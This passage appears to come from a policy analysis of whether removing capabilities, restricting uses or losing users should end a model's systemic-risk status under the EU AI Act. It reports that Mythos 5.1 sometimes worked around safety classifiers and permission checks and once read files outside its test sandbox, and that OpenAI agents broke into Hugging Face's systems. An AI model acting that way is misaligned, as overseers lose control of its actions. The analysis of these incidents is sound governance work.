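A filter that removes whole documents from the training data can miss dangerous passages in otherwise harmless ones. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a much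 weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the compute to about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, but no worse in more distant subjects.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning. At the largest size, a model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had unlearned medicine through RMU. Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, but bigger models also needed less retraining to catch up, relative to the compute used to train them.

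These results help a provider argue that the filtered knowledge is absent from the model and that filtering is more than a mitigation. The provider would still need to show what it removed and how it checked the result. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered training data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of either step.

### Retraining and distillation

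A provider can retrain a finished model from scratch on filtered data, which takes roughly as much compute as the original training. For the company in the example, that means another 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption would apply to the new model too. The old model's status would not change, but the company would file a separate notification for the new one and could attach a rebuttal describing the filtering.

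Distillation may be a less expensive way to remove a dangerous skill. DeepSeek's student models kept much of their parent model's ability because they were trained on examples of it in the parent's outputs. If the developer first makes the parent unlearn a skill, those outputs contain no good examples of it, so the student does not acquire whatever remains hidden in the parent's parameters.

Lee and colleagues tested this idea with Korean, and with multiplication and division. Their student models, which started from random parameters, took much longer to relearn the missing skill than the unlearned parents did, and some took nearly as long as models that had never learned it. Students were less resistant to relearning when unlearning had damaged the parent's useful skills or left some of the unwanted skill in place.

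They also developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages an unlearned model's parameters and then repairs the model through distillation. The damaged parameters are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model is lost. (This α is unrelated to the one in the formula for CUT.) At α = 0 the parameters are unchanged, and at α = 1 only noise is left. More damage makes the capability harder to bring back but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to check all of it.

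If that ratio held for the company's model, the repair would take 1.8 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half the compute used in the original training run. This would raise the model's total compute to between 4.8 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, putting it further above the threshold even though the repair had made it less capable.

The ratio may not hold for larger models, because it comes from tests on very small ones; the model in the language test had 100 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with the WMDP questions on biology and hacking. UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's general-knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

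### What removal leaves behind

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use it if a document or search tool supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions on dangerous biology and gave the models a research summary containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, made them worse at using the summaries. However, no combination of defences worked in every test.

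The provider could reply that someone who can find the right document hardly needs the model, a point O'Brien and colleagues also make. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a model that can read hundreds of papers, combine them and correct a beginner's mistakes. A claim that a capability is absent should therefore apply to the model when it has the search tools and documents its users have.

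Removal works best for knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked for biology, while similar attempts to make models less toxic had mixed results. Relatively few documents detail how a virus spreads, but insults and prejudice appear throughout the training data, and a model needs no special knowledge to repeat them.

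Hacking ability is harder to remove than dangerous knowledge of biology. Unlearning can lower a model's score on the WMDP hacking questions, but these mostly test knowledge of tools and techniques. Finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same skills as repairing one: reading code, reasoning about it and trying again after a failure. Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction, but those skills are much easier to separate than attack and defence.

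Li and colleagues accept that unlearning knowledge about hacking may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved users the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. This could be a sensible way to sell a model, but the provider could not use it to support a claim of lower capability, because it would still be running the dangerous version.

The capabilities that could lead to loss of control are even harder to remove. This risk depends on a model's ability to plan, code and act for long periods without supervision, and a developer can't filter these abilities out as it could a subject like virology. They are also what customers pay for. Removing all virology knowledge from a model would not reduce this risk or the risk of hacking.

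All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those with systemic-risk status. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP per model, roughly a thousandth of the compute behind the company's model. *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* (both 2026) still used Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, for their tests on dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter missed, or work out a missing fact from related subjects. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering could instead become more effective as models get larger, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

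### Which claims could succeed?

The most credible claim is that a model cannot help with biological weapons from its own knowledge. Filtering the data before training best supports this claim. Unlearning followed by distillation into a fresh model is promising but less proven. Unlearning alone is too easy to reverse, and refusal training does not reduce capability.

| Risk | Could removal support a claim of lower capability? |
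|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, for the model's own knowledge, if the result survives further training |
| Chemical weapons | Possibly, but these experiments did not try to remove the knowledge |
| Hacking | For some specialist knowledge, but not for the underlying coding skill |
| Loss of control | No, because the abilities involved are general ones |
| Discrimination or disinformation at scale | No, because neither requires specialist knowledge |

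Even if a provider successfully argued that it had removed a model's dangerous biological capabilities, the model would probably keep its systemic-risk status if it still matched the most advanced models in coding and reasoning. But because the Article 55 measures should be proportionate to the risk, a provider with good evidence could ask to do less about biological weapons and put the effort into preventing hacking and loss of control.

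## Should restricting a model's uses count?

The company in the example has changed its terms of use to allow only translation and customer service, without removing any of the model's abilities. It argues that the model no longer presents a systemic risk because nobody may use it for hacking or virology. How much a restriction should count depends on what kind it is.

### Four kinds of restriction

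A provider can narrow the uses of its model in four ways:

- train a model that can do only one thing;
- forbid certain uses in the licence or terms of use;
- give access only to customers it has vetted;
- build filters or limits on tools into the product around the model.

Only narrow training changes what the model itself can do. The European Commission gives the example of a speech-transcription model, which is not general-purpose despite its training compute because it does only one thing competently. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only play chess, simulate the weather or generate music. A model that is not general-purpose cannot have systemic-risk status, and its provider would not owe the documentation duties in Article 53.

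This example doesn't help the company, because it depends on what a model can do rather than what its users are allowed to do. The company's model can still write code and answer questions about chemistry. The company could fine-tune it heavily for translation, but the Commission treats specialisation after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The company would have to prove that the other abilities were gone, and the unlearning experiments suggest that a little retraining might bring them back. A provider has a much clearer case if it trained the model for one task from the start.

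| Restriction | What it changes | How the provider could undo it | Does it apply to a stolen copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for one task | The model's abilities | Train the model again | Yes |
| Licence terms | What customers may do | Rewrite the terms | No |
| Vetted access | Who can use the model | Admit more customers | No |
| Filters and tool limits | What the product does | Change the product | No |

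Licence terms are the weakest of the four. They may stop an honest business from using the model carelessly, but someone planning a cyberattack will not worry about breaking a contract. Samwald and colleagues evidently expected some customers to ignore such terms, since the Code suggests that signatories collect information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow.

### The case against giving credit

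The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A general-purpose model remains one whether its provider offers it as a download or keeps it on its own servers and sells access. Restricting a model therefore does not stop it from being general-purpose, but the definition does not settle whether the model still presents a systemic risk.

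A stronger objection is that the provider can lift most restrictions whenever it likes. Suppose the Commission ended a designation because the provider sold its model only to hospitals, and the next day the provider began selling it to everyone. The Commission would have to prepare a new designation and hear the provider before the extra duties applied again. Until then, the public could use the model, but the provider would have no duty to assess or reduce systemic risks.

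Restrictions on customers also don't apply to the provider's own staff and experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, based on later tests, the company believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI had effective safeguards but had not applied them where the agents were running. After the incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access.

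A thief who copied the parameters could ignore the restrictions, just as they could ignore a cap on inference compute. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra partly by encrypting checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. This kind of security protects the model itself, unlike a limit on customers, which covers only one way of reaching it.

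Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, and one in 1,000, or ten in total, would misuse the model. If the provider cuts its customers to 50, the expected number of misusers falls to 0.05, even if its vetting catches nobody. But if the chance of the model being stolen was 2% a year before the cut, it would still be 2%. Losing systemic-risk status would end the provider's duties under it, including the duty to secure the model against theft.

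The distinction between models and systems also gives a reason not to count external filters. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds an interface and other components. On that definition, an external filter is part of the system, but systemic-risk status applies to the model. They give the example of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, although the model may still have contained the data.

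The distinction between models and systems is useful, but the Code does not apply it strictly. Although signatories assess models rather than systems, they should consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it, because it affects the risk.

Finally, the Code treats these restrictions as safeguards. Its examples of safety mitigations include limiting access to vetted users and filtering a model's inputs and outputs. It also lists changes to licences or usage restrictions among the steps a signatory can take when a model's risks are unacceptable. This fits the Commission's position that mitigations don't justify excluding a model from the status. However, the list of mitigations also includes filtering training data, which can prevent a model from learning something at all, so a measure on the list may still change the model's capabilities.

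### The case for giving credit

Lawmakers wrote in Recital 111, which the European Commission reproduces, that thresholds and benchmarks "could take into account the way the model will be placed on the market". The Commission could use this passage to justify a general rule, such as a different benchmark for models that only vetted organisations can use. The passage is less useful to a single provider seeking an exception, because it concerns thresholds and benchmarks that apply to all providers, and "could" leaves the choice to the Commission.

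Annex XIII supports the provider more directly, since its criteria include autonomy and access to tools. It would be inconsistent to count tools as evidence of capability when a provider adds them but ignore their removal.

Supporters can also argue that giving no credit for restrictions discourages providers from adopting them. A provider that sells only to vetted customers gives up revenue and pays for the vetting, yet it would have the same duties as a rival that sells to anyone.

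This argument is weaker than it looks, because a provider can already do less under Article 55 when its restrictions lower the risk. A signatory to the Code may also sell a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, so it may have to limit a dangerous model to vetted users to sell it at all. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their strongest cybersecurity functions in September 2026, with no public sign that they expected to lose systemic-risk status as a result. The incentive problem is more serious for a provider whose model is already acceptable without restrictions, because it gains little from further caution.

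On balance, the Commission's rule is right for a model that still matches the most advanced ones. Restrictions on the model's use should affect how much safety work the provider does, but the provider should still have to do some. The rule would be too strict if the Commission extended it to models designated mainly because of how their providers offered them, since restricting such a model could remove the reason for its status.

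### When access to tools was the reason

In the earlier example, the Commission in March 2027 designated a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Suppose it did so mainly because the provider had given the model a web browser, a place to run code and permission to work for days without supervision. The model completes 70% of a set of hacking tasks with these tools and 20% without them. The provider withdraws the tools and requests reassessment.

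The provider can fairly argue that the Commission relied on a fact that is no longer true. Keeping the designation would turn a judgment about how the model operated in March into a permanent one.

But access to tools is different from the ability to use them. Samwald and colleagues list the ability to use tools among a model's capabilities, and list access to tools separately, with the other circumstances that can create risk. Withdrawing the browser removes only the access. A customer could write a short program that carries out the model's instructions in a separate browser. If customers can reach 65% on the hacking tasks this way, withdrawing the browser hardly reduces the danger, though it makes the model less convenient to use.

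The designation should therefore end only if access to tools was decisive and has ended in practice. The Commission should judge the model with the best tools its customers could connect, so it should use the 65% score rather than the 20%. If the provider's technical controls prevented customers from connecting any tools, and the model then scored close to 20%, the provider would have a good case for ending the designation. The provider of an open-weight model could hardly make this case, because it cannot control which tools people connect to their own copies.

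If the provider withdraws the tools early in the six months it must wait before requesting reassessment, its records can show whether customers kept finding ways around the limit.

### One model with two names: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its safety report on the release, *System Card* (2026), describes them as two configurations of one model with identical parameters. Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for approved users. Customers can also use the model through Claude Security, a product that looks for software flaws.

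| Route to the model | Who can use it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | The general public | Filters on high-risk requests |
| Mythos 5.1, directly | Vetted people and organisations | Approval by Anthropic |
| Claude Security | All Claude Enterprise customers | The product only scans code and suggests repairs for people to review |

Fable's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

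The filter triggered consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1, tested without safeguards, wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Fable performed worse because another model was answering, so the result is not evidence that its parameters contain less skill than those of Mythos.

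Anthropic tests the model without safeguards because it considers that version the most relevant to its risk assessment. The Code similarly defines "model" to cover versions with different tools and safeguards, and signatories assess the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. If Anthropic asked the Commission to remove systemic-risk status from Fable alone, the request should fail because Fable and Mythos are the same model.

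Restricting one configuration of a model to the United States does not take the model off the EU market. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos directly at launch. But Fable has the same parameters as Mythos and is generally available, and Anthropic names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose models in Europe.

The case also shows that restrictions can change. The previous version, Fable 5, came out in June with filters that sent some requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In September Anthropic began to allow Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code, though not to write exploits for them. It expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session. The change may well be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them.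 But a status decision that relied on the June restrictions would have been out of date within three months.

Anthropic's safeguards still deserve weight. It commissioned two outside organisations to test the cybersecurity filters and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, its highest rating for a way round the filters. It describes bypassing them as extremely difficult but not impossible. This is good evidence that Anthropic is reducing the risk from misuse, as Article 55 requires, but it does not show that the model has become less capable.

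### Selected testers: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the same rating as GPT-6.1 Terra, because of what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI limited the public version to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and blocked the creation of exploits "for now".

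A small group of testers got full access. According to Fortune (2026), it includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's programme for trusted cybersecurity users. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so the public cannot judge how carefully it chose them. The AI Office could demand the names, but that power would be less useful if the model had lost its systemic-risk status and OpenAI no longer owed the related duties.

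OpenAI's wording gives some support to a provider who argues that restrictions should count. If Astra is Critical only "with the right tools and access", a version without them might fall below that level. But the testers have both, so the condition is met for them. OpenAI also kept the Critical rating for the whole model after restricting the public version. Its framework, like the Commission's rule, treats the restriction as a response to the capability.

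Astra's public safeguards are better than those on OpenAI's earlier model, but people can still get past them. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests that tried to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from OpenAI, and a request that is not refused does not always get a useful answer. Even so, a regulator could not treat the dangerous functions as unavailable to the public.

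OpenAI also designed the restriction to be temporary. It plans to extend the advanced functions from the testers to Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. In August it had already offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Axios adds that many defenders had complained of frequent refusals from leading models, so there are good reasons to widen access besides commercial ones.

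The model's autonomy can increase just as quickly. On 29 September, 26 days after the release, OpenAI (2026) added "dots" to Astra's safety report. Dots are agents that run continuously and use Astra as their underlying model. They changed how long and how independently Astra can work, and autonomy is one of the Annex XIII criteria, though the new product does not show that OpenAI removed any cybersecurity restriction. A reassessment that took several months could easily be out of date by the time it was finished.

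### What would make a restriction count for more?

A restriction deserves more weight if the provider enforces it technically. The company in the example could build a service that accepts only text for translation and blocks any answer that isn't a translation, instead of relying on its terms of use. The Code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks and retraining. The company should also apply the limit to its own staff and experiments, or explain how it controls the risk there.

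When a model acts on its own, a limit on its uses must also withstand the model's own attempts to get around it. In its monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and related cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. In a separate test, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. A provider that relies on a tool limit should therefore enforce it in software that the model cannot change.

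Someone outside the company should verify that the restriction works. The Code requires signatories to admit independent evaluators, who usually also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its abilities are fully brought out. The larger the difference, the more the restriction achieves and the greater the danger if it fails.

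The provider should also have to notify the Commission before it lifts the restriction, as it must when the facts behind an accepted rebuttal are about to change. The Code similarly requires a signatory to finish a new risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that undermines its case for the model's safety, such as giving the model access to more tools. But this requirement applies only to models with systemic-risk status, so it would lapse when the model lost that status, which is when it would be most useful.

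The Commission would therefore need to write the duty into any decision that removed a designation because of a restriction. It could require the provider to give enough notice for the change to be examined, and make the decision lapse if the provider lifts the restriction without permission. Article 52(5) does not mention such conditions, and a provider might challenge them. But without them, the Commission would have good reason to give an easily reversible restriction almost no weight.

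The company's current terms of use meet none of these conditions. If it built the translation service, let outsiders test it and promised to give notice of changes, it could reasonably ask to monitor customer misuse less under Article 55. It would still have to protect the model's parameters, because anyone who stole them could use the whole model for more than translation.

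## Should a smaller market presence count?

The company in the example has lost most of its customers to rivals. It could argue that a model hardly anyone uses can't do much harm, and if that argument failed, it could stop selling the model. The argument is good for harms that grow with each user, such as bias, but much weaker for an attack that needs only one capable user.

### How the law counts users

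Two of the Annex XIII criteria for designation concern users. One is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no figure.

A provider with falling sales may find it hard to get below 10,000 registered businesses, because the Annex refers to those that can use the model, whether or not they still do. If 12,000 European firms have registered and 9,000 of them have stopped using the model, the presumption arguably applies until the provider closes the unused accounts. On a stricter reading, "has been made available" covers every business that ever had access, so the number can never fall. That reading would make little sense in a reassessment, which concerns the model as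 it is now.

Falling below 10,000 users would remove only the presumption of high impact. The Commission could still find a high impact if, for example, the remaining customers included most of Europe's banks. It would also have to consider the other criteria. The 10,000 figure doesn't directly affect the company in the example, because its model has the status through training compute. User numbers matter most to a provider whose model the Commission designated mainly for its reach.

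Counting users is also difficult in practice. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published the study with five others to inform work on the Act, but the study does not represent the Commission's position. The main problem it identifies is that many developers connect their own products to a model through an API, a channel that lets one program use another. If the company has 40 business customers left, and one of them runs a customer-service chatbot that 3 million people use, the company's records would still show only 40 customers.

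Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that every business giving many people access to general-purpose models should report each model's user numbers monthly. The regulator would add up the figures for each model. They reject public substitutes such as download counts and search volume because these measure popularity rather than use. They also reject surveys because most people don't know which model they are using. They suggest that reach might count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

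This system would show when a model loses users as well as when it gains them. Röttger and colleagues expect that a status based on reach would need regular reassessment, for example every month. Article 52(5) is much slower, because a provider must wait six months before each request for reassessment. But if the status changed every month, a provider near the threshold would keep stopping and restarting its safety work. A lasting fall in users is therefore a better reason to remove the status than a fall in a single month.

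### Is capability enough?

A model that has lost its reach can still meet the definition of systemic risk, because actual or foreseeable harm to the public is an alternative to reach. A provider that shows its model has lost its reach would be in a better position if capability alone were not enough for the status.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the status but not sufficient. Article 51 seems to give the status to any model that has them. Hacker and colleagues read it together with the definition in Article 3(65), which contains three elements:

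- The risk is significant for health, safety, fundamental rights or society.
- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- The risk can spread at scale across the value chain.

They argue that without the first and third elements, all of the most advanced models would have systemic-risk status, even one whose near-perfect guardrails meant it presented no systemic risk.

A provider with few customers could rely on the third element. If 40 firms use its model for their own paperwork and none builds a product on it, there is hardly a value chain through which a risk could spread. Hacker and colleagues also warn that a compute threshold may wrongly cover models that took a lot of computing power to train but have a limited role in society. The provider could argue that its model is one of these.

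The European Commission puts more weight on capability. Under paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, high-impact capabilities determine whether a model has the status. The evidence the Commission recommends for a rebuttal includes benchmark scores and the length of text a model can handle, but not user numbers. It accepts in paragraph 33 that a model with high-impact capabilities might, exceptionally, present no systemic risk. The disagreement is therefore about how large that exception is. In its answers to questions about the Act, the Commission writes that some "powerful AI models that are widely used" could pose systemic risks. That phrase mentions both capability and use, but a one-line explanation for the public carries little legal weight.

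Hacker and colleagues have the better reading of the text. Article 52(2) lets a provider show that its model presents no *systemic risks* even though it meets the threshold, which would be odd wording if only capabilities mattered. But their reading is of limited help to a provider with few customers, because the definition depends on whether a risk *can* spread, and a provider can take on new customers at any time.

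Hacker and colleagues think less advanced models can also create systemic risks, and they do not want the law to cover fewer harms either. They criticise the Act because an older model can lose its systemic-risk status while its risks and uses stay the same.

### Harms that grow with each user

Röttger and colleagues make the best case for counting users. They are concerned about biases that have little effect in one conversation but add up over millions. A chatbot might favour one side of a political debate, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or give misleading answers about climate change. A model doesn't need to be advanced to do this. They expect these harms to be less severe than the worst that advanced capabilities could cause, but think these harms are almost certainly happening already.

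Suppose a biased model changes the vote of one user in 200. With 10 million users, it would change 50,000 votes, which could decide a close national election. If the model lost 99% of its users, it would change 99% fewer votes, or 500, even though it would be just as biased. A provider deserves full credit for such a fall in users, whether or not it intended one.

User numbers are a poorer measure of dependence on one supplier. Hacker and colleagues describe how a single model can underlie hundreds of products, so that the same error appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. The damage also depends on where people use the model, so one with 30 customers could still be critical if they were hospitals or payment companies. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave such critical settings out of their definition of reach, so their monthly figures would not measure this kind of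 dependence.

A smaller market presence reduces some manipulation risks more than others. The Code defines the risk of harmful manipulation to include attempts to influence both large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers". A smaller user base makes it harder for a model to mislead the public directly, but does little to stop someone with a single account from using the model to deceive a minister.

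Even where user numbers measure the harm well, the harm may not count as a systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues argue that bias does not require advanced capabilities, but Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to those capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader rule, but they conclude that a risk qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Bias that is equally bad in old and new models would then fall outside the definition, however many people it affected.

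A provider's argument from falling user numbers is strongest for harms that the definition may not cover. The risks that the definition clearly covers, such as help with weapons and hacking, depend much less on the number of users.

### Harms that need only one misuser

The Code lists "asymmetric impact", where a few people can cause disproportionate harm, among the features that can contribute to systemic risk. Biological attacks fit this description because they do not require many people to misuse a model. For such risks, the important number is the chance that at least one user attempts an attack.

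Suppose that each user attempts one with probability p, independently of the others. With N users, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

Np is the expected number of users who make an attempt. If one user in a million would do so, a model with 1 million users would have one such user on average, and the chance of at least one attempt would be 63%. The table shows how the result changes with the number of users and the assumed rate.

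| Users | Chance if 1 in 100,000 would attempt an attack | Chance if 1 in 1 million would | Chance if 1 in 10 million would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, when a provider falls from 10 million users to 1 million, the expected number of attackers falls from 10 to 1, but an attempt is still more likely than not. This drop helps a lot with a crime such as online extortion, where each attacker adds to the damage, but much less with a pandemic, where the first successful attacker could do most of the harm. A provider has to fall to perhaps 100,000 or 10,000 users before the chance of any attempt becomes small.

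The table shows the chance of an attempted attack, whether or not it succeeds. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each result would move down a row. At one attacker per million users, the chance of a successful attack would then be 63% with 10 million users and 9.5% with 1 million. The attacker rates are illustrative rather than measured, and the results depend heavily on them. With 100,000 users, the chance of an attempt is 63% at the highest rate in the table and 1% at the lowest.

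The most doubtful assumption is that misusers are a random share of users. People planning an attack may choose a model for different reasons than other users do. Suppose the company's users fall from 1 million to 100,000 because rivals offer better translation. If would-be attackers stay because the company checks its customers less carefully than its rivals do, the expected number of attackers is still 1 and the chance of an attempt is still 63% rather than 9.5%. But if attackers prefer a stronger model and can get access to one, they may leave first, and the risk would fall faster than the number of users.

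The calculation also depends on these assumptions:

- **Each account belongs to one person.** A business account may give thousands of people access to the model, and one attacker may open dozens of accounts.
- **Users act independently.** An organised group can share methods, so one member's attempt makes others more likely.
- **The rate covers a fixed period.** If one user in a million attempts an attack each *year*, a model that keeps 100,000 users for ten years has the same 63% chance as a model with 1 million users for one year.

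The last point is particularly relevant to an old model. Its provider may see a small but loyal group of customers as proof that the danger has passed, even though the cumulative chance of misuse keeps rising for as long as those customers have access.

User numbers also leave out thieves who steal the parameters and employees who misuse the model. A fall in users should therefore count for little in assessing the risk of catastrophic misuse unless the provider can also show who left, who stayed and how well it protects the model.

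### Ways of leaving the market

A provider can also reduce a model's reach on purpose. "Withdrawing" a model can mean several things, and they differ greatly in how much risk they remove.

| Form of withdrawal | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|
| Removed from the provider's chatbot, but still sold to developers | Developers and the users of their products |
| Suspended for a time | The provider's staff |
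| Withdrawn from the EU only | Customers elsewhere |
| Retired, with the parameters kept | The provider's staff |
| Retired, with every copy deleted | Nobody |

OpenAI may remove an older model such as GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but still sell developers access through its API. Most of the public would think the model was gone, but it would still be on the market and could reach millions of people through other companies' products. Removing a model from a chatbot could reduce large-scale bias if few developers use the model. It would do little against a skilled attacker, who can use an API as easily as a chatbot.

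Temporary suspension is a weak reason for removing the status, since the model may return within days. It can even be a sign that the risk has grown. Measure 4.2 of the Code by Samwald and colleagues requires a signatory whose model presents unacceptable risks to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. If suspension ended the status, the provider would be free of its duties just when its own assessment had shown they were needed.

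#### Leaving only the EU

Withdrawing a model only from the EU market changes the legal position more than it reduces the danger. It removes most harms that depend on European users, such as bias in the answers they receive, but someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital or develop a virus that spreads to Europe.

According to the European Commission, a developer is not a model's provider under the Act if it first supplies the model outside the EU and excludes its distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the provider.

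This rule is written for models that have never been on the EU market. The company in the example has already sold its model there, and European firms may have built it into products they still sell. The company would at least have to end those uses before it could claim a similar exclusion, and the Guidelines do not confirm that a model can be excluded once it has been on the EU market.

#### Keeping or deleting the parameters

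When a provider retires a model everywhere but keeps its parameters, customers can no longer misuse it, and the number of outside users in the formula above falls to zero. But someone could still steal the parameters, the provider's staff could still run the model, and the provider could put it back on sale. Providers may keep parameters for a long time. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep those of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

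Deleting every copy of a model is the only form of withdrawal that removes all of these risks. Providers may have backups, and some may have installed the model on a customer's own computers. The company in the example would have to delete both its original model and the compressed version, which are legally the same model. Deletion would not affect separate models that other companies had trained on the model's outputs. But once no copy remains, nobody can evaluate or secure the model, so keeping its status would serve no purpose.

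#### Open-weight models

The provider of an open-weight model cannot delete every copy. It can remove the download page and ask other websites to do the same, but people may have saved the model, modified it and passed it on. The Commission can order a recall from the market, but the order does not erase those copies.

Official user numbers would also be misleading here. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model privately because they don't expect these users to add much to a total in the millions. That is reasonable for bias, which matters when many people use a model, but not for catastrophic misuse, because an attacker may run a private copy to avoid being watched.

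A provider has little control over copies it released years ago, which is a good reason to ask less of it. But it can still monitor how people use the model, and the Code's methods for this include searching public forums and known malware. It can also offer tools that help others reduce the risk. An open-weight model that is still dangerous should therefore keep its systemic-risk status even after the provider stops the downloads.

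### What a provider still owes after retirement

The Code already reduces a provider's work when a model leaves the market. Samwald and colleagues define post-market monitoring, which includes collecting users' feedback and giving independent evaluators free access to the model, as running from a model's release until its "retirement" from the market. That duty therefore ends without any decision on the model's systemic-risk status, though other duties last longer.

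| Duty under the Code | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring | When the model retires from the market |
| Regular six-monthly report updates | When the model is no longer among the provider's most capable models on the market |
| Security against theft and unauthorised access | When the provider publishes the parameters or securely deletes them |
| Keeping technical and safety documentation | No sooner than 10 years after the model's release on the market |
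| Keeping records of serious incidents | No sooner than 5 years after the incident or the record, whichever is later |

The security rule closely matches the risk of theft. A thief can take a model that nobody buys any more, so the provider must protect it until there is nothing left to steal. The main exception is for models weaker than one that anyone can download. A provider that keeps its old models indefinitely may have to secure some of them for decades, which gives it a reason to delete those it doesn't need.

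The ten-year rule matches the risk less closely, because the period starts when the model enters the market, not when it leaves. If the company released its model in February 2025 and retired it in February 2027, it would have to keep the documentation for at least another eight years, but if it retired the model in February 2034, it would have to keep it for only one more. Investigators might need the documentation long after that, for example if someone used a stolen copy of the model in an attack.

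It is also unclear whether an open-weight model has been retired from the market if its provider closes the download page but other websites still offer it. The provider could argue that it no longer supplies the model. The AI Office could reply that the definition refers to the model's availability, not the provider's own sales, and that monitoring is still useful while people can download it.

All of these duties apply to models with systemic-risk status. If the Commission removed the status on the day a model retired, the provider would no longer have to protect the parameters it kept. It is safer to keep the status and let individual duties end when they no longer serve a purpose. The provider would then have little to do beyond security and record-keeping.

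### What if the provider still uses the model itself?

A retired model may still be useful to the company that made it. Even if the model has no outside users, the company could use it to sort customers' messages, screen job applicants or write training data for a successor.

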